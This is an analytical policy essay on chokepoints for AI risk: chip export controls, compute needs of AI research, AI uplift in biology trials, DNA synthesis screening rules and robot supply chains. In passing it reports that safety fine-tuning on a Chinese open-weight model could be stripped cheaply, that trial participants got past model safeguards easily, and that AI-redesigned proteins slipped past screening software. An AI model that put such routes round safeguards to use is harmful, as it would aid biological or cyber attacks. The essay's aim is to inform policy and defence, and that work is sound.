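The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts c at about 5 for the models that use the most computing. With k and g both at 10, the lag is about seven months. With g at 3, it is about ten months. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the computing gap, doubling it takes a hundredfold gap instead of a tenfold one. A government can lengthen its lead by denying more chips to a rival, but each extra month requires a much bigger gap than the last.

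Real models lag by roughly this much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. One pair of models can't confirm the formula, and distillation may have helped Moonshot, which Anthropic has accused of training on Claude's outputs.

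### Does AI research itself need chips?

If researchers need large numbers of chips to discover better algorithms, then chip controls slow those discoveries too, and regulating a physical input gives governments some influence over the digital domain. But the controls will keep getting less effective, however well officials enforce them, if researchers can make those discoveries with very little computing power.

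Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each one, he used the original research paper to work out the total operations in its experiments and the power of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various compute caps. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict limits on advanced AI.

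About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap of 8 H100s, or of the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. Nine of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that the new version ran faster. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

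His count probably understates how much computing research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies kept secret. It also gives every innovation equal weight, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer. The Transformer, the most important of these innovations, took little computing to develop. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use computing more carefully, so a cap might stop fewer innovations than the count implies.

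Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, slightly more than the November rule lets a Chinese customer rent from one data centre without a licence. Caps at that level might begin to matter, but a cap of 8 H100s would be almost impossible to enforce.

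In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, which will matter a great deal if AI models become able to do the thinking. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing, from how strongly the companies shifted towards computing.

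The basic model gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking and computing replace each other easily. If the two start out equally important, ten times as much thinking with the same chips raises research effort about 4.6-fold. The other model assumes that researchers have to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best ones, and these tests have become more expensive as AI models have grown. This second model gives a σ of about zero, so ten times as much thinking doesn't raise research effort without more tests.

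The two results contradict each other, and the data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed the number of large tests a company could run never changed, which makes the second result especially weak.

Companies' spending gives some support to the second model anyway. Ho reports that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, and that MiniMax and its Chinese rival Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if small tests were enough. One OpenAI researcher has said that many ideas work well in small models and then fail in large ones.

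It seems that researchers often need few chips to come up with an idea but many to find out whether it works at scale. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival that wants to lead the field, but they do much less to slow one that waits for others to test a method and then copies it.

AI systems that do research would need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, for training and for running AI models as separate possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the last of these. He asks whether the software loop, in which AI improves AI, could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore gives 1.07 doublings in the number of AI researchers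 the chips can run, which is barely enough for the loop to keep accelerating.

Tadepalli's simulations produce a lasting acceleration in 49% of cases. He warns against reading that as a probability, and the model leaves out experiments, which could be the tightest limit. Progress in efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions for acceleration in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that a government trying to slow AI down would usually achieve more by slowing that progress than by slowing the growth in what AI can do. But efficiency improvements are mostly ideas and code, which are much harder to control than chips.

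### Chinese open-weight models as a test

Chinese developers have had restricted access to the best chips since 2022, and most of them publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Their models are therefore a good test of how long an advantage in chips lasts.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. In hacking ability, the gap in October was six to seven months. A shortage of chips would produce such lags, but Chinese companies also have less revenue, so the controls may explain only part of the lag.

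In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They report that both start-ups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the leading American systems. The chairs also conclude that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. They say that much of Chinese developers' progress rests on distillation, and that the developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose.

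The investigation looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's summary, which adds that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

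These examples show a gap in chip controls. American export rules can limit the chips Alibaba uses to train Qwen models, but they don't affect Airbnb's use of the finished models, which it runs on infrastructure in the United States. Three companies and a download count don't show how much of the American economy depends on Chinese models, and the chairs were arguing for new restrictions.

The chairs compare the trend with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress ended up paying $5 billion to remove. The comparison works only in part, because a model is harder to find than a radio on a mast but easier to replace once found. A company can rename and modify a model until nobody recognises it. DoorDash said that it could switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately, and that replacing a model built into a larger system might take up to six months.

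The report's evidence on hacking is more worrying. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months before. Zhipu was already on an American trade blacklist. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, someone could cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400.

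### Is a policy built on chips out of date?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. Smuggling makes export controls hard to enforce. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient use, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors charged. Countries benefit from AI by using it across their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

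The comment is right that chip controls can't hold back the spread of a capability for long. Its argument about efficiency is less convincing. It treats better algorithms as a way around a chip shortage but leaves out what companies with plenty of chips will do with the same algorithms. Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and doubts that greater efficiency can make up for such a gap. Zhipu's own chief executive has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Running even small models across a whole economy also takes a lot of computing, so a country with few chips would struggle to do it.

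Chatham House accepts that chip controls have limited Chinese companies' computing, and wants governments to keep them and add other layers. It suggests thresholds on training compute, limits on who can send requests to advanced models and how many they can send, and identity checks on cloud customers. The thresholds and cloud checks still depend on control over computing, and better algorithms will weaken them too unless governments keep lowering the cutoffs. Lower cutoffs would cover many more harmless users. A threshold that had to fall tenfold every year would soon cover university laboratories and ordinary businesses.

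In practice, the hold gives overseers the time between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and the release of an open-weight model that can match it, currently about four to seven months. The US government took eighteen months to replace a single chip rule, so it would need to have its response ready before the closed model appears.

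## Can controls on synthetic DNA stop AI-assisted biological attacks?

Chip controls apply before a dangerous AI model exists. A biological attack also requires a physical step late in the process, which gives governments a second chance to intervene after the model has spread but before it has been used to hurt anyone.

The value of that opportunity depends on how hard the physical work remains for people with AI advice. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with AI than without it. They have measured uplift in laboratory work and in desk-based tasks, with very different results.

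### From a file to a pathogen

To use a genetic sequence stored in a computer file, someone has to turn it into physical DNA or RNA, usually by ordering it from a company that makes it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) relay the view that this step remains the key chokepoint for catching misuse. The buyer also needs cells, chemicals, equipment and a laboratory clean enough to keep out other microbes.

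Even with all of that, written instructions leave out much of what biologists call tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a culture sterile or recognise unhealthy cells. Biologists mostly learn these skills by practising beside someone more experienced. An attacker would then have to produce enough of the pathogen and spread it.

An attack succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four stages and an amateur has a 50% chance at each. About 6% of attempts would get through all four. An AI that made the design stage certain to succeed would raise that to only 12.5%. To make a large difference, AI has to help with the laboratory work as well as the design.

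### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main methods. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

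The tasks represented steps in building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. AI made no detectable difference to this result, which the trial was designed to measure.

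AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

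The trial could easily have missed a large effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The study is better evidence about how hard the work is. More than nine in ten participants in each group failed, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. They also did the tasks separately and never had to make the whole sequence work. An attacker would have a harder job, but might have more than eight weeks to do it.

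The results surprised forecasters and experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%.

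### What novices achieved at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only research from one task to the next. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Most did one task each, either with or without AI. The models dated from the same period as those in the Active Site trial, and many were the same.

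Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The paper reports this as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change for most readers. The gain is still large and contrasts sharply with the laboratory results.

| What novices had to do | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
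| Complete three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Keep human cells growing | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Answer virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Answer questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |

On the last two tests, the novices with AI also beat experts without it, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. The novices had a slight advantage in this comparison because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On a third test, in molecular biology, the experts scored higher.

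AI made no clear difference to novices' scores on one long virology problem, and those without it scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the problem was based on. They suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, since it could no longer help by finding the right source.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That may show that the safeguards were weak, but some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

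### Why the results differ

Hands-on skill explains some of the gap. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any AI model, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

Novices are also poor at getting good answers out of AI. On several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models working alone outscored novices using the same kind of model. In the laboratory, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

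But some of the failures came mainly from the models' advice rather than from participants' lab skills or questions. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These are digital mistakes that newer models may not make. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents now match or beat biologists with PhDs at the well-documented computer work in this field. The barrier that the trial measured in 2025 was therefore partly physical and partly the models' poor advice, and the poor advice could disappear much faster than the physical difficulty.

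The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models gave more useful troubleshooting advice than experts with PhDs.

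The fivefold gain is in writing plans, so it fits the desk results. The laboratory finding is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many of the novices who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. More than half of Active Site's internet group grew cells without AI.

### Experts and newer models

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. There are a great many novices, but they start so far from success that most would still fail even with a large uplift from AI. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that AI can't supply, so better advice might be all they still need. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents help both groups, because they can run specialised design software for people who couldn't use it themselves and let experts test far more designs than before.

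Nobody has yet run a trial like Active Site's with experts instead of novices. One of that trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), explains that this would be harder because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work itself might be dangerous. The novice trial alone took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

AI companies can't wait that long before each release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after it ended. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading models, so by then people could probably download models as capable as those the trial had tested. METR's author proposes running such trials about every six months and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are bad. This would work for a model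 that a company keeps on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Most of the public evidence on 2026 models comes from written tests and the companies' own judgements. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory methods during real experiments, then asked nine models to work out suitable changes, a task that laboratory scientists do routinely. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned only 59.2% of the marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

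Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed the lower threshold but not the higher, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic placed the later Mythos 5.1 between the same two thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

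These judgements don't necessarily contradict the Active Site results. The models are about a year newer, and someone with a basic technical background may be well ahead of a student who has never worked in a laboratory. Anthropic also has good reason to assume the higher risk when it is uncertain. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, says Anthropic relies heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic last added an automated test for the higher threshold in May 2026.

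Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters how novices with AI would do if Active Site repeated its trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% would succeed with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI, and they may have overcorrected, since most forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have been too low.

### How synthesis screening works

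Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material is made. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into who the customer is and why they want the sequence, and can refuse the order or report it.

Synthetic DNA has some properties of a good chokepoint, because suppliers can refuse a customer and can measure an order by its length in nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. However, supply is far less concentrated than in chip making. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them.

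Screening began as a voluntary practice. After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, companies responded by developing screening software, well before the government published its first guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't properly vetted the buyer.

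In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the requirement would have covered orders of at least 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and at least 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

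### What the new American policy requires

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes how the policy works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

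The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. The previous rules applied to the sale of these machines. Under the new rules, the machine itself must block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous and test whether software and suppliers catch them. Previously, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

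A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar them from federal money for up to five years. It can also count against their whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays.

Officials will phase in the policy, with full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the presidential order. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Endy doubts the agency will get enough for the work it has to do in so short a time. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, since no law requires it.

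### Buyers and suppliers outside the rule

The policy applies only to people who receive federal money. *A risk-based framework* puts the share of American research on human pathogens without federal funding at about 25%. The share of the risk that the policy misses is probably larger, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. The policy reaches such a person only if the supplier they approach screens all its customers.

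Some suppliers will screen all their orders. A company that sells to universities may find it simpler to put every order through the same software, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will push the industry that way. But a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do.

That is one reason American DNA makers want a law that covers the whole market. Encryption controls, by contrast, failed partly because they lost industry support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter for compulsory screening signed by leaders of DNA makers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so some of this support may be commercially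 motivated.

Two bills in Congress could provide such a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

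NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the merged bill early in the next Congress. It would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the detailed rules, so even on that schedule the private market would not have them until about 2028.

Other governments have moved at a similar pace. The table shows where the UK and the EU stood, as Mehta and Hopkins described it in about March 2026.

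| Rule | Who must screen | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose funding for up to five years | Full force in October 2027 |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | None | Published |
| EU Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

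The EU proposal goes further than the American policy because it would apply no matter who funds the buyer. Member states would enforce it and audit suppliers according to risk.

American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Buyers in the United States make 30–40% of the world's purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate best fits a law covering the whole American market. The November policy covers only part of that market, so its foreign reach must be smaller. China had no national screening rules when Mehta and Hopkins wrote, but its largest suppliers, including BGI, had joined an international industry group and said they screen orders.

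### What partial coverage can achieve

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants screening to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

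Suppose that exactly 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% of those catch a dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random would then catch it 72% of the time. If someone approached three such suppliers, the chance that at least one failed to catch the order would be

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

That looks like a poor barrier. But the chance that at least one supplier flagged it would be

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%

Screening at this level is therefore much better at giving warning than at preventing someone from obtaining DNA, provided that suppliers report what they find and someone acts on the reports. The new policy requires verified screening software to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and these reports may prove as useful as refusing the orders. A flagged order can arrive months before any harm, while the buyer still has all the laboratory work to do, so it adds to the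 warning time, W.

Attackers wouldn't choose suppliers at random if they knew which ones didn't screen. Sentinel Bio's remaining target is for policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers those are. This conflicts to some extent with openness, because researchers and legislators need to know how much of the market screens.

### Old machines and other routes

The requirement for benchtop synthesisers applies to new machines, but laboratories already own many older ones, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's account. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. This gap should shrink as the older machines wear out, and it would shrink faster if the government paid for replacements.

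Gronvall also worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when biologists can alter DNA in many ways without building it from scratch. Some dangerous pathogens also already exist in laboratory collections. Other rules, such as the American restrictions on transferring certain pathogens and toxins, have to cover those. These rules depend on inspecting laboratories and vetting their staff.

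These other routes generally demand more skill or privileged access, so screening is likely to be most effective against people who have a design from a computer but little skill or access. This is the group that AI could enlarge most. Screening would do much less to stop a government weapons programme or an expert who works with pathogens every day. Automated laboratories could reduce the skill anyone needs, which would make controlling the materials more important.

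### AI-designed sequences

Synthetic DNA is a physical product, but the software that screens orders for it has to keep up with digital change. Some screening software has missed AI-redesigned proteins. In work published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft researchers and several screening companies updated the software to catch most of the redesigned proteins likely to work, though it still missed a few.

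That repair went well because the people who found the weakness told the companies before they told the public. More repairs will probably be needed. Mehta and Hopkins expect policies that rely on lists of known sequences to become obsolete quickly as AI design tools improve. Reviewing the rules every two or four years is too slow to address each new tool, so the controls depend heavily on how often NIST updates its list and repeats its tests. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test software specifically against AI-designed sequences.

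NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could use the mark to recognise where a design came from. The supplier could infer little from a missing mark until most design tools added one, and people can keep running older open tools that don't.

### Screening, vaccines and detection

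The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against building harmful biological agents from scratch, but finds that enforcement isn't keeping up as technical barriers fall. If that is right, some attempts will eventually get past screening, and governments will need defences that work when screening fails.

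Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic comes from nature, an accident or an attack, including one by a state or an expert who never ordered synthetic DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is similarly broad. It treats screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, responding and recovering. Tracing attacks could deter people who expect to be identified, and a country that can contain an outbreak is a less attractive target.

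Vaccines are slow to develop because human trials take months even in an emergency, as they did for Covid-19. Monitoring for unusual infections can let that work begin earlier, and hospitals can prepare before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. None of these measures prevents the first infections, but refusing or reporting a DNA order might.

The forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey give a rough idea of the combined value of prevention and preparedness. The median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak (including laboratory accidents) in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage at 0.3% before learning the trial's results, and 0.2% afterwards. For an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, a 0.2% chance is an expected loss of $2 billion in that year. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast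 would rise to 0.7%, and the expected loss to $7 billion.

Those forecasts are guesses about an event with almost no history, and individual answers varied enormously. Even if the true risk is a tenth as high, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. That makes it hard to justify leaving NIST without a secure budget for the tests the November policy depends on.

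## Do robots create new chokepoints or remove old ones?

Most novices in the Active Site trial failed at the laboratory work, whether or not AI advised them. A capable robot could do that work for them, and it could do the same for anyone whose plans now depend on other people's skill or consent. But robots are manufactured goods that a government can license, inspect or keep out of the country, so they might also provide a new chokepoint.

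### What robots can do so far

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests them on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice attempts and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

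OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at housework. They put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts between them, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A simulated robot never overheats or wears out its gears, so a model's score in simulation is weak evidence of reliability. The score also depends on the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

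Scores are lower in tests on real machines. XDOF, a robotics company, had Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for OpenAI's previous Astra model two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

The best factory result comes from Google DeepMind, which tested its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

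If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and someone would have to stand by to correct the mistakes. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive as saying that the model had a few weeks of extra training and got only slightly worse when it moved to the real line. The same model is less dependable on other jobs. It succeeds in sweeping rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The trial shows that a humanoid can quickly learn one narrow factory job, but that is a long way from replacing a factory worker.

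Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground, which evaluates robot models for their developers, says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

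Robots are awkward to regulate as products because the body belongs to the physical domain, but the software that controls it improves at digital speed. An official might approve a robot that can only carry boxes and find six months later that the same machine, with no new parts, can use tools.

### Who builds them

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, most of them arms fixed in one place. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports more than 600,000 installations that year. China installed 354,000 of them, about nine times as many as the United States, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of their home market. The federation expects annual installations to grow steadily to 806,000 in 2029.

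Humanoids are far rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 in 2025, according to Chan's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 and another's of more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

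China's dominance is clearer than the total number of humanoids produced. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the 19,100 humanoids in the lowest count, and AgiBot and Unitree alone made three-quarters, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC puts China's share at 77.9%, but that may be the share of robots sold there rather than made there.

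Small businesses can already afford humanoid robots. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $300 million and its shipments at 9,700 humanoids, so its average revenue per robot was at most about $31,000. Unitree launched a small humanoid at $5,900 in 2025, although the basic version had no working fingers.

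### Are the parts a chokepoint?

A humanoid is largely a set of joints. Each one contains an electric motor, gears that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement, and sensors that measure the result. Most of these parts are similar to ones used in cars, drones or factory machines.

| Part | Where supply is concentrated | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China, but with many makers | Motors from drones, electric bicycles and factory machines |
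| Precision gears | Japan for decades, with Chinese makers growing | Simpler gears that are heavier or less exact |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, with 94% of the main type in 2024 | Weaker magnets in larger motors |
| Batteries | China, with over three-quarters of lithium-ion cells | Cells from cars and power tools |
| Sensors | Spread over several countries | Phone cameras and car sensors |
| Onboard chips | Nvidia is a leading supplier | Slower chips, or computing over a network |

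Magnets are the most concentrated of these. The 94% figure is an International Energy Agency estimate. China used this leverage in April 2025, when it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk said that this had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

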